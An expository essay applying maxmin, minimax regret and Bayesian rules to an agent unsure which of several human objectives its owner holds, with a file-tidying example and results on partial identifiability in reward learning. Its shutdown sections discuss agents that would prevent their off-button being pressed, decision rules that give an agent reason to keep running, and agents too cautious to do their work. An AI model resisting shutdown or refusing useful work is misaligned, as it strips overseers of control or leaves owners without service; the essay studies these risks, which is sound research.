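# Decision rules for an agent that knows a human objective only up to a set of candidates

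## An agent whose evidence leaves several human objectives standing

An artificial agent that works for a person has to infer what she wants from her instructions, her corrections, and the choices it has watched her make. Often this evidence rules out most of the objectives she might have but leaves several possible. The objectives that fit all the agent's evidence form the candidate set. If more evidence of the same kind would not narrow the set to one objective, the agent has to act on the set as it is.

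Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when the evidence fits more than one human objective. Maxmin chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Under a deference rule, the agent hands the choice to the human in certain cases. These rules interest people who want to keep artificial agents under control, because it seems that an agent unsure what its owner wants ought to be willing to let her switch it off. Simple arithmetic can test whether an agent following a particular rule would do so in a particular situation.

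### Why more data may not help

The idea of a set that data cannot shrink to a point comes from econometrics, the study of what economists can infer from data. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, separates two sources of uncertainty. The first is statistical imprecision, such as the error in estimating a population average from a random sample, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The second is an identification problem, which persists however large the sample becomes. Tjalling Koopmans made this distinction in 1949 by supposing that a researcher knew the exact probability distribution of the observations, as though from an endless sample. Whatever she still could not determine is an identification problem.

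Missing answers give the simplest case. Suppose 80 percent of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question, and 60 percent of those who answer say yes. Those yes answers come from 48 percent of everyone surveyed. The 20 percent who did not answer might all have said no, or all yes, so the true share lies between 48 and 68 percent. In general, the interval is as wide as the fraction of people who did not answer, so a survey ten times as large with the same response rate would not narrow it. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that recent American election polls commonly have response rates below 2 percent. A pollster who assumed nothing about the non-respondents in such a poll would have an interval more than 98 percentage points wide.

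Econometricians call a quantity partially identified, or set-identified, when data and assumptions narrow it to a set of possible values but not to a single one. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, combine sampling error and partial identification in a small model. A policymaker wants to know the effect of a policy on her own population. She can estimate the effect in a study population, and she knows only that the two effects differ by at most *k*. Her estimation error falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the sample size, but *k* does not change. If one observation has a standard deviation of 10 and *k* is 1, then at 100 observations the standard error is also 1. At 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.1, but the effect in her own population can still lie anywhere in an interval of width 2 around the study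 population's effect.

A researcher can shrink an identified set only by bringing in data of another type or adding an assumption. In an example from Manski, three clinicians' records, taken separately, bound their patients' survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we assume that the three groups of patients have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. But Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that inference becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger.

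Manski finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be correct. He also complains that people who defend picking the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence, and then treating it as true, rarely ask whether this leads to good decisions. The same complaint applies to an agent with a set of candidate objectives. If it adopts the simplest objective consistent with its instructions, it will act with full confidence on something its owner never told it.

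### The file store

Suppose an agent tidies a file store. So far, its owner has only told it to delete idle duplicates and keep files in daily use. The agent then finds single copies that nobody has opened for years, which neither instruction covers.

Two objectives fit everything she has said. Under Space, she wants the store cleared of whatever nobody uses, so she wants these files gone. Under Records, she wants it cleared only of what exists elsewhere, so she wants them kept. Both objectives imply exactly the instructions she has given. A thousand more instructions about duplicates and daily files would fit both equally well, so the candidate set {Space, Records} is set-identified. (Ordinary human feedback can leave an agent with a set of this kind for more general reasons too.)

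The agent can Delete the files, Stop (leave the files alone and shut down), or Ask the owner and do what she says. The table gives three versions of the problem, with the value of each option first under Space and then under Records. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Case | Delete (Space, Records) | Stop (Space, Records) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |
| B | (20, −1) | (0, 0) |
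| C | (10, −10) | (−15, 0) |

In case A, deletion gains as much if she wants the files gone as it loses if she wants them kept. In case B, deletion would free a lot of room and destroy little of value. In case C, the disk is full, and leaving the files in place halts the whole system. This lowers the payoff by 15 under Space. Under Records, the payoff stays at 0 because the files survive and nothing else matters under that objective.

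Ask doesn't need its own column, because the owner answers either Delete or Stop and the agent does what she says. She names the option that is worse for her own objective with probability ε = 0.1, the human error rate, and the better one otherwise.

### One prior, many priors, or none

A Bayesian assigns each objective a probability. Let *p* be the probability of Space. In case A the expected value of Delete is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10, and the expected value of Stop is 0. An agent that maximises expected value deletes the files if *p* is above one half, stops if *p* is below one half, and is indifferent if *p* is exactly one half.

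The problem is that *p* depends entirely on the agent's prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the probability of the new observation under one, divided by its probability under the other. Instructions about duplicates and daily files are equally probable under Space and Records, so this ratio is 1 and *p* never changes. An agent that starts with *p* at 0.51 deletes the files, an agent that starts at 0.49 stops, and nothing the owner said accounts for the difference. More generally, Lim (2026) notes in *Partially Identified Ambiguity* that a standard Bayesian analysis under partial identification can be highly sensitive to the choice of prior, because the data do not resolve the unidentified part. Dominitz and Manski add that there is commonly little credible basis for choosing a prior.

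A Bayesian could reply that the agent may know what other owners of file stores tend to want. If most of them want old files gone, that would be a respectable reason to set *p* above one half. But this is a new kind of evidence, and it helps only if this owner resembles the others. Survey researchers similarly assume that people who did not answer resemble people who did. That assumption is sometimes sound, but Manski objects to making it by default.

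A second approach keeps probabilities but uses a set of them, and the agent guards against the least favourable prior in the set. Suppose the agent can defend putting *p* between 0.3 and 0.6 but cannot narrow the range further. The lowest expected value of Delete over that range is −4, which is worse than the 0 from Stop, so the agent stops. If the defensible range is 0.6 to 0.9, the lowest expected value of Delete is 2, so the agent deletes. When new evidence arrives, the agent can apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately, which is called prior-by-prior updating. More instructions of the old kind leave every prior unchanged.

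Lim illustrates how evidence can change one part of such a set of priors and leave the rest unchanged. The effect of a policy in a study population is either −2 or 2, and the effect in the target population lies within 1 of it, so the target effect falls either between −3 and −1 or between 1 and 3. Every prior in the set gives each interval probability one half but may spread that probability within the interval in any way, which Lim calls full ambiguity. Data from the study can show which interval is more likely, but not where in the interval the target effect lies.

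Economists use sets of this kind on current policy questions. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, study a central bank whose data don't settle how the economy responds to its interest rate. One of their rules minimises the highest expected loss over all the economic structures that fit the data. Another minimises the highest regret over the same structures.

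The third approach uses the bare set of candidate objectives, without probabilities. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, borrows Daniel Ellsberg's word "ambiguity" for uncertainty that a probability distribution may not be able to express. If the agent in case A admits every value of *p* from 0 to 1, the lowest expected value of Delete is −10. It occurs at *p* = 0, where Records is certain, so it equals the value of Delete under Records. A worst-case reasoner therefore makes the same choice with a set of all priors as with a bare set of objectives. Using a set of priors helps only when somebody can justify leaving some of them out.

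### Maxmin and minimax regret

*A* is the set of options, Θ is the candidate set, and *w*(*a*, θ) is the value of option *a* under objective θ. Decision theorists discard dominated options before applying any further rule. One option weakly dominates another if it does at least as well under every objective and strictly better under at least one. This step removes no options in the file store, because in all three cases Delete is better under Space and Stop is better under Records.

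The statistician Abraham Wald studied the maxmin rule (many authors write "maximin") in 1950. It takes the lowest value of each option across the candidate set and chooses the option for which that value is highest:

$$\max_{a \in A}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ w(a,\theta)$$

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book the following year and found the rule too pessimistic, since it considers only the worst that can happen. His alternative starts from regret, which is how much less an option yields under a given objective than the best available option yields under it:

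$$R(a,\theta) = \max_{d \in A} w(d,\theta) - w(a,\theta)$$

Minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{a \in A}\ \max_{\theta \in \Theta}\ R(a,\theta)$$

In case A, the lowest value of Delete is −10 and the lowest value of Stop is 0. Maxmin selects Stop.

To calculate regret, the agent first finds the best available value under each objective. This is 10 under Space, from Delete, and 0 under Records, from Stop. Ask cannot change these figures because it yields a mixture of the other two options. The agent then subtracts each option's value under an objective from the best value under that objective.

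| Option, case A | Lowest value | Regret under Space | Regret under Records | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The largest regret is 10 for both options, so minimax regret does not settle which to take. A small change in either payoff would break the tie. If the gain from deletion under Space were 11, the rule would select Delete, and if the loss under Records were 11 instead, it would select Stop.

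The two rules disagree because, as Manski puts it, maxmin considers the worst outcome in absolute terms and minimax regret considers the worst outcome relative to the best achievable. He says they are equivalent only in special cases, chiefly when the best achievable value is the same in every state of the world. In case A, the best achievable value is 10 under one objective and 0 under the other. Manski applies both rules to choosing treatments for patients, where a single scale such as survival may be available.

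In the file store example, however, both rules compare a number from the Space column with a number from the Records column, which makes sense only if a unit of value means the same thing in each. Someone has to decide that losing wanted records is as bad as clearing unwanted clutter is good. The owner's instructions do not settle this, and doubling every number in the Records column would break the tie in favour of Stop.

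### Three tests for shutdown

Maxmin stops in case A. It would be easy to conclude that an agent following maxmin will let its owner turn it off, and the conclusion would be premature. A standard of comparison comes from Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*. Thornley asks for agents that shut down when a shutdown button is pressed, that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and that otherwise pursue goals competently. Stated for orders in general, these give three tests:

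- **Obedience:** the agent stops when told to.
- **Non-interference:** the agent neither prevents nor brings about the order to stop.
- **Usefulness:** the agent otherwise does its task competently.

Thornley observes that an agent that always did what humans want would need no special provision for shutdown, since it would shut down whenever they wanted it to. He studies a shutdown button because nobody knows how to build that agent reliably. He also proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, an agent that prefers its button unpressed will try to prevent humans from pressing it. An agent with a candidate set falls between these two because it aims at what its owner wants but knows only part of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) formally connects shutdown with uncertainty about human objectives. It treats the shutdown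 problem as a special case of an assistance game, a model in which a machine serves a human whose preferences it does not fully know.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, changes the tests in two ways. He drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, arguing that it may not be bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. He also ties the requirements to specified circumstances, since different shutdown behaviour may be desirable in different situations. Both changes are reasonable for his purpose of assessing arguments about existential risk, but the ban is worth keeping for an agent that tidies files. If the agent provoked its owner into switching it off whenever it was unsure about a file, it would be a nuisance, and her order would be little evidence of what she wanted.

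Caution and shutdown tolerance don't always occur together. In case A, nobody has ordered the agent to do anything. It stops because 0 is greater than −10, and it could have carried on if the table had been different. Its choice is therefore poor evidence of whether it would obey an order.

Stopping is not always cautious, either. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) discusses a stronger notion of safe shutdown with two separate conditions, that the agent always shuts down when requested and that shutdown is never harmful. Case C violates the second condition, and Stop has the lowest value in its row, −15, so a rule that guards against the worst case gives the agent a reason to keep running. *Human Control* (2023) also models the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, which requires that any subagents have shut down too. It counts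 the shutdown problem as solved when the human's expected utility is not negative, so an agent that severely harms its owner by halting on command has not solved it.

An agent can also be too cautious to be useful. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* notes that an agent that seeks its own shutdown is fairly safe, but such an agent shuts itself down instead of doing its work. The file-tidying agent would come close to this if it met an unfamiliar file every morning and chose Stop each time. Its owner would never have to worry about switching it off, but her disk would stay full.

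## What human feedback cannot settle about a reward function

The candidate set in the file store has only two members, but research on how machines learn what people want usually deals with larger sets and with agents that take many steps. Such an agent's objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state. Its policy specifies what it does in each state. In reward learning, a program infers the reward function from human feedback, such as demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two attempts was better.

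### Rewards that produce the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of feedback as a function *f* that maps the human's true reward function *R*\* to data. With unlimited data, the learner knows *f*(*R*\*) exactly. But any other reward function *R* with *f*(*R*) = *f*(*R*\*) would produce the same data, so no learner can tell the two apart. The function *f* therefore sorts reward functions into groups, and the candidate set is the group that contains the true one. In the file store, *f* turns an objective into instructions, and Space and Records fall into the same group.

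*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a geometric picture that also works for limited data. Suppose the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. If the human prefers one outcome to another, the true weights must give the preferred outcome at least as high a total. Each preference therefore rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The weights that no preference rules out form the feasible region, and its volume measures the remaining ambiguity.

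For the file store, let the features be duplicates deleted, daily files kept, and old single copies deleted. The owner's instructions require the weights on duplicates and daily files to be at least zero, but the weight on old copies can have either sign. The scale of the weights is also hard to learn. If a set of weights fits every comparison, so does the same set multiplied by 30, because the option with the higher total still has the higher total.

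### Shaping, shifting and rescaling

Suppose the agent has to get rid of a duplicate file. It can delete the file at once for a reward of 4, or move it to the trash for a reward of 0 and empty the trash one step later for a reward of 5. The agent discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for each step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, the trash route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent uses the trash. The table compares this reward function with three altered versions.

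| Reward function | Delete at once | Move to trash | Empty trash | Value of trash route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | Trash |
| Shaped | 4 | 9 | −5 | 4.5 | Trash |
| Doubled | 8 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Trash |
| Shifted down by 1 | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2.6 | Delete at once |

The shaped version is an example of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′. The function Φ, called a potential, gives each state a number, here 10 when the file is in the trash and 0 otherwise. The agent gains 0.9 × 10 = 9 when it moves the file to the trash and loses 10 when it empties the trash. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 9 and the two cancel. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best.

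A human who always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best. Her demonstrations would rule out the shifted version in the table, but they would fit the original, shaped and doubled versions equally well. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a demonstrator's policy shows every optimal action in every state, the candidate set contains exactly the reward functions that share those optimal actions.

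The human's choices can be more informative if she sometimes makes mistakes. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that she chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), so she makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The number β measures how reliable she is. If β is 1, she takes the trash route about 62 percent of the time under the original rewards, where it is better by 0.5, and about 73 percent of the time under the doubled rewards, where it is better by 1. A learner that knows β can therefore recover the scale of her rewards.

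The remaining ambiguity comes from potential shaping and what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. The latter moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

Usually nobody knows β. If the doubled rewards are correct and β is one half, she again takes the trash route 62 percent of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats a change of scale and a change in noise level as interchangeable.

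Econometricians reach a similar result from models of repeated choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a person's choice probabilities in a state depend only on the differences in value between her options there, so changes to the reward that raise the value of all those options equally do not change her behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this holds however rich the data is. Both works use a normalisation, a convention that selects one member of the candidate set to represent the rest. The normalisation makes estimation possible but adds no information about the person.

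Comparisons leave different features of the reward function unsettled. Suppose that the human compares complete trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions from the start of the task onwards, and makes Boltzmann mistakes with a known β. Skalse and colleagues show that the candidates can still differ by potential shaping, if the potential is the same in every starting state. They can also differ in any way about situations that the agent cannot reach. If she also compares fragments of trajectories, the candidates can no longer differ by shaping. In the table, for example, moving a file to the trash is worse than deleting it at once under the original rewards (0 against 4) but better under the shaped rewards (9 against 4).

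Comparing every possible fragment, including a step with an empty fragment to fix the zero point, would settle the reward for everything that can happen. Knox and colleagues assume that the two fragments have equal length, so adding a constant to the reward for every step changes both sides by the same amount and does not affect the comparison. This shift is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length. It can do serious harm in a task that can end early, as in the table, where the trash route takes two steps and direct deletion takes one. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 for every step until it reaches a goal. If the learned reward is +1 a step instead, the best policy is never to reach the goal.

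### When the ambiguity is harmless

A large candidate set is harmless if its members all rank policies in the same order, because the agent can then pick any one of them and behave as the human would want. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling. If a human's behaviour fits the Boltzmann model, the remaining candidates therefore all rank policies identically, as long as the agent works in the environment where she gave her demonstrations.

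Perfectly optimal demonstrations guarantee only that the candidates share their best policies. Except in trivially small problems, the candidates may rank the other policies differently, so an agent that cannot carry out the best policy cannot reliably identify the second best.

Even if a human compares outcomes without error, her comparisons may not determine the best policy. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0, while a risky one yields either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal probability. With a prize of 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice, but with a prize of 9 it is worth −0.5 and is the worse one. The human ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases, with the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. To show which action is better, she would have to compare the gambles themselves.

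Ambiguity that was harmless during training can also become harmful when something changes. Suppose the agent in the trash example becomes less patient, so γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The trash route is now worth 2.5 under the original rewards, so direct deletion is better. Under the shaped rewards, the trash route is worth 9 − 2.5 = 6.5 and remains the best choice. The learner could not have determined from the demonstrations which of these reward functions to use.

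Changing how the environment works has a similar effect. Skalse and Abate describe a grid so slippery that an agent trying to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward function might give it 1 for each outcome. Another might give it −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If the grid stops being slippery, an agent that tries to go right gets 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

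Skalse and Abate prove that any change to the environment's dynamics, however small, allows disagreements as large as their distance measure permits. They prove the same for a change in γ if the agent's actions affect where it goes. These are worst-case results over the whole candidate set, so they do not show that a typical learner would fail badly after a small change. Skalse and colleagues also point out that the result about dynamics requires rewards that depend on the state an action leads to.

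The file store goes wrong in a more ordinary way, because the old single copies put the agent in a state its instructions did not cover. Skalse and colleagues say no guarantee is possible when the agent can reach states very different from those it learned in. Its behavior in those states depends mostly on the assumptions built into its learning algorithm.

Combining different kinds of feedback can rule out more reward functions. In the trash example, demonstrations reveal the shift but not the shaping, and comparisons of single steps reveal the shaping but not the shift, so together they rule out both. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources always give more information together than either does alone, provided neither contains all the information in the other. They add that most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, and suggest collecting data from several environments.

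### Preferences and planning errors

All these results assume that the learner knows how the human turns her objective into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a human by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits her behaviour if *p*(*R*) is the policy she follows.

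Their first theorem shows that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that returns the human's actual policy whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits. This holds even with perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation, because the theorem already assumes that knowledge. If the file store's owner keeps the files she uses daily, she may want them and act sensibly, or she may want them gone and fail every time to delete them.

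Armstrong and Mindermann then ask how well an agent could do if it knew nothing about the reward function. They use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, for rewards between −1 and 1. Whatever policy π the agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R)$$

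To see why, take the reward function *R* with the widest gap in value between the best and worst policies. This gap is the largest possible regret. The set also contains −*R*, under which the best and worst policies trade places. The agent's regret under *R* is how far its policy's value falls below the best policy's, and its regret under −*R* is how far that same value is above the worst policy's. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

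Case A of the file store has this structure, since the values under Records are those under Space with their signs reversed. Delete and Stop each have a largest regret of 10, while an agent that tossed a fair coin would have an expected regret of half that, 5, under each objective. Minimax regret cannot guarantee a better result than this when every reward function is a candidate. Maxmin does not help either, because over a fixed number of steps a reward of −1 for everything gives every policy the lowest possible total, so all policies tie.

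Preferring simple explanations of a person's behavior is not enough to identify her reward function. Simplicity is usually measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some of the simplest pairs of a reward function and a planner are absurd by this measure. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that outputs the observed policy anyway. Another rewards the human for doing whatever she does. Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also makes it hardly any longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person who pursues her goals competently from one who pursues the opposite goals with perfect incompetence.

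Armstrong and Mindermann's results hold only for programming languages they consider reasonable, because program length depends on the language. They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, citing the amount of detail in human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Even if they are wrong about this, the reversed explanation is still a problem because it is about as simple as the sensible one.

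People nevertheless infer each other's preferences all the time, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how rational they are. An agent cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone, but a designer can build them in. Doing so shrinks the candidate set, often a great deal, but may exclude the true objective if the assumptions are wrong.

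Some useful assumptions are fairly weak. Skalse and Abate consider a learner that wrongly takes the human to be Boltzmann-rational. It still finds a reward function with the same best policies as the true one in that environment if the human takes every action occasionally and the best actions most often. Knox and colleagues assume that people judge a fragment by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available, rather than by the reward collected along the way. Unlimited comparisons of this kind always identify the best policies. In a delivery game on a grid, the assumption also predicted their human subjects' choices better than the standard model did. However, it requires people to recognise good decisions, which is harder in fields they know little about.

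Knowing the form of someone's irrationality may still not be enough to identify the best policy from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study agents that discount hyperbolically, which in the simplest case means dividing a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*. Psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting fits people better than exponential discounting does. For example, an agent might receive a reward of −1 for joining a gym, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 one step after that. Before joining, the agent values the plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it joins. At the gym, it values exercising at −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents is generally not enough to identify the correct best policy.

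### Comparing units across objectives

Even a correct model of human choice does not provide the common unit of value that maxmin and minimax regret require. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a person's choices between gambles fix her utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. An agent with one objective can ignore both, but they can change the choice of an agent that compares numbers from several objectives.

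In case B, Delete is worth 20 under Space and −1 under Records, and Stop is worth 0 under both. If we set Ask aside for now, the largest regret is 1 for Delete and 20 for Stop, so minimax regret selects Delete. Multiplying every value under Records by 30 would not change the preferences or choices of an owner with that objective. But it would raise Delete's largest regret to 30 while Stop's stayed at 20, so the rule would select Stop instead.

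Maxmin selects Stop in both versions, because Stop's lowest value is 0 and Delete's is −1 in one version and −30 in the other. But adding a constant to the values under one objective can change maxmin's choice. If we add 2 to both values under Records in the original case B, Delete's lowest value becomes 1, Stop's remains 0, and maxmin selects Delete. Minimax regret is unaffected, because the constant cancels when the agent subtracts one value from another under the same objective. Maxmin can also depend on scale. In case C, it selects Delete, because Delete's lowest value is −10 and Stop's is −15. If we double the values under Records, Delete's lowest value falls to −20 and maxmin selects Stop.

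*Policy Aggregation* (2024) discusses the same difficulty for an agent that serves several people with different reward functions. It criticises earlier proposals, including egalitarian ones that prioritise the worst-off person, because their results change when someone's rewards are rescaled or shifted. Maxmin over a candidate set has the same form as the egalitarian proposals, with one person's possible objectives in place of several people's reward functions.

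One remedy is to rescale each objective so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate include dividing by the gap between the best and worst policies among the ways to standardise reward functions before measuring the distance between them. Rescaling removes arbitrary scales and constants, and regret becomes a fraction of that gap. In case B, Delete then scores 1 under Space and 0 under Records, and Stop scores the reverse. The two options tie under both rules, and case B can no longer be described as a large gain against a small loss. The same tie occurs in cases A and C, and whenever two objectives rank two options in opposite orders.

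A wider range of options can bring some of it back. Suppose the agent could also wipe the whole disk, with a value of −20 under Space and −100 under Records. Stop then loses 20 of a range of 40 under Space, a regret of 0.5. Delete loses 1 of a range of 100 under Records, a regret of 0.01, so minimax regret selects Delete. This seems sensible, since losing a few old files is minor compared with losing everything. But wiping the disk is worse than stopping under both objectives, so if the agent discards dominated options before it rescales, it removes that option and the tie returns. The answer therefore depends on the order of two seemingly routine steps.

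Skalse and Abate's standard measure divides instead by the square root of the sum of the squared rewards, after removing differences due to shaping and redistribution. This is convenient in proofs. They show that all the distances in their family agree up to a constant factor, which is enough for their purpose of ensuring that a small distance means a small regret. This agreement is too loose for choosing between Delete and Stop, because a constant factor changed the choice in case B.

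One suggestion for one-off choices is to set the value of one option to zero and the overall length to 1. If Stop is set to zero, Delete scores 1 under Space and −1 under Records, so maxmin selects Stop. If Delete is set to zero instead, Stop scores −1 under Space and 1 under Records, so maxmin selects Delete. Under minimax regret, the two options tie in both cases.

Putting the zero at Stop may appeal to a designer who wants a cautious agent. Maxmin then chooses another option over Stop only if that option is better under every candidate objective, and rescaling cannot change whether such an option exists. But this caution comes from the choice of zero, not from what the owner wants. In case C, the agent would stop and let the full disk halt the system, because it would score that loss of 15 as zero.

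Human error could also supply a scale. If the owner is equally noisy whichever objective is hers (the same β under both), her error rates show how far apart the options are. An error rate of 10 percent under each objective would then mean that Delete and Stop are equally far apart under both, and minimax regret would tie. The original values in case B would not fit this model, because if a gap of 20 produces errors 10 percent of the time, a gap of 1 produces them about 47 percent of the time. This method has the advantage of starting from behaviour, but only one of the objectives is hers, so nobody can observe how often she would err under the other.

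A good that matters equally under both objectives would be a firmer basis. Suppose the owner would pay up to £20 to have the files cleared if Space is correct, and up to £1 to keep them if Records is correct. The original numbers in case B are justified if a pound is worth the same to her either way. That is still an assumption about her, but it is easier to believe of one person with one bank balance than of two different people.

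## Maxmin and minimax regret in a single choice

If the owner of the file store can put a price in pounds on clearing or keeping the old files, the values under Space and Records share a unit, and the agent can apply both rules unchanged. The table gives the results when the only options are Delete and Stop.

| Case | Lowest value of Delete | Lowest value of Stop | Maxmin | Largest regret of Delete | Largest regret of Stop | Minimax regret |
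|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 0 | Stop | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| B | −1 | 0 | Stop | 1 | 20 | Delete |
| C | −10 | −15 | Delete | 10 | 25 | Delete |

In case C, Stop's largest regret is 25 because the agent loses 15 under Space when it could have gained 10.

### Floors and shortfalls

Maxmin selects the option with the best worst case, which is Stop in cases A and B but Delete in case C. A designer who wants maxmin to produce shutdown therefore has to know that the worst case of shutting down is less harmful than the worst case of anything else the agent could do. That is plausible for an agent tidying a half-empty disk, but much less so for one halfway through moving a company's payroll to a new server.

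In case B, an agent using maxmin gives up a gain of 20 to avoid a loss of 1, and it would make the same choice if the gain were 20 million.

Maxmin can also keep an agent running for a poor reason. Suppose a third objective also fits the evidence in case A, and under it the owner is so unhappy with the whole store that Delete is worth −50 to her and Stop −51. Delete now has the better worst case, so maxmin selects it. The choice rests on a difference of 1 under the third objective and ignores the 10 at stake under each of the others. Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, objects to maxmin on this ground. Maxmin guards against states in which outcomes are very bad, even if the choice hardly affects them, while minimax regret guards against states in which the choice makes a large difference. In the example, the third objective gives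 Stop a regret of only 1, so Delete and Stop still tie under minimax regret.

With two options and two objectives that rank them in opposite orders, minimax regret selects the same option as a Bayesian who gives each objective a probability of one half. Both select Delete if Delete's advantage under Space is larger than Stop's advantage under Records. Someone who adopts minimax regret to avoid choosing a prior may therefore still decide as if they had chosen equal probabilities.

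Minimax regret and a Bayesian with equal probabilities can disagree when the set has more than two objectives. Suppose Space splits into two objectives with the same values, one for an owner who dislikes clutter and one for an owner who needs the room. A Bayesian who spreads probability equally over the three objectives now assigns a probability of two thirds to the owner wanting the files cleared, and so deletes them in case A. Minimax regret still gives a tie, because listing an objective twice doesn't change any option's largest regret.

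Cui (2021), in *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification*, finds a similar coincidence for treatments whose effects lie within known bounds. If the agent may not randomise, minimax regret matches a rule that weights each option's best and worst results equally. Cui also applies several rules to survey data on 3,010 young American men, asking who would earn more by going to college. For one student, college was the recommended choice under a rule based only on the best possible result, but not under maxmin or minimax regret. Cui concludes that no single notion of the best decision exists under partial identification.

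### Deleting a fraction of the files

As the coin toss in case A showed, the agent can lower its largest regret by splitting its choice. Let *G* be how much better Delete is than Stop under Space, and *D* how much worse it is under Records. If the agent gives Delete a share *a* and Stop the rest, its regret is (1 − *a*)*G* under Space and *aD* under Records. Raising *a* lowers one regret and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

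$$(1-a)\,G = a\,D \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a=\frac{G}{G+D}$$

The largest regret is then *GD*/(*G* + *D*), which is less than both *G* and *D*. Charles Manski worked out this fractional rule in 2007 for a planner who assigns patients to two treatments.

| Case | *G* | *D* | Share to Delete, minimax regret | Largest regret | Share to Delete, maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |
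| B | 20 | 1 | 20/21 | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 25 | 10 | 5/7 | 7.1 | 3/7 |

Splitting changes maxmin's choice in case C as well. A share *a* is worth 25*a* − 15 under Space and −10*a* under Records. Maxmin chooses *a* = 3/7, where the two values are equal, and this raises the worst-case value from −10 to about −4.3.

For Manski's planner, a fraction is a share of the patients. An agent with many old files can copy this in case B by deleting 20 of every 21. If Records is right, the owner is missing most of her files, a loss of 0.95. If Space is right, one file in 21 is still in her way, which is also a loss of 0.95. But deleting a fraction works this way only if value rises in proportion to the number of files. In case C it probably doesn't, because deleting half of them may free enough room to keep the system running.

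With a single file, the agent can mix the two options only by tossing a weighted coin. Its expected regret in case B is again 0.95 under either objective. After the toss, the agent has either deleted the file, with a regret of up to 1, or left it alone, with a regret of up to 20. If regret counts only after the toss, the coin is worse than choosing Delete. Most of the fractional rule's appeal therefore depends on judging the agent by its plan before the toss.

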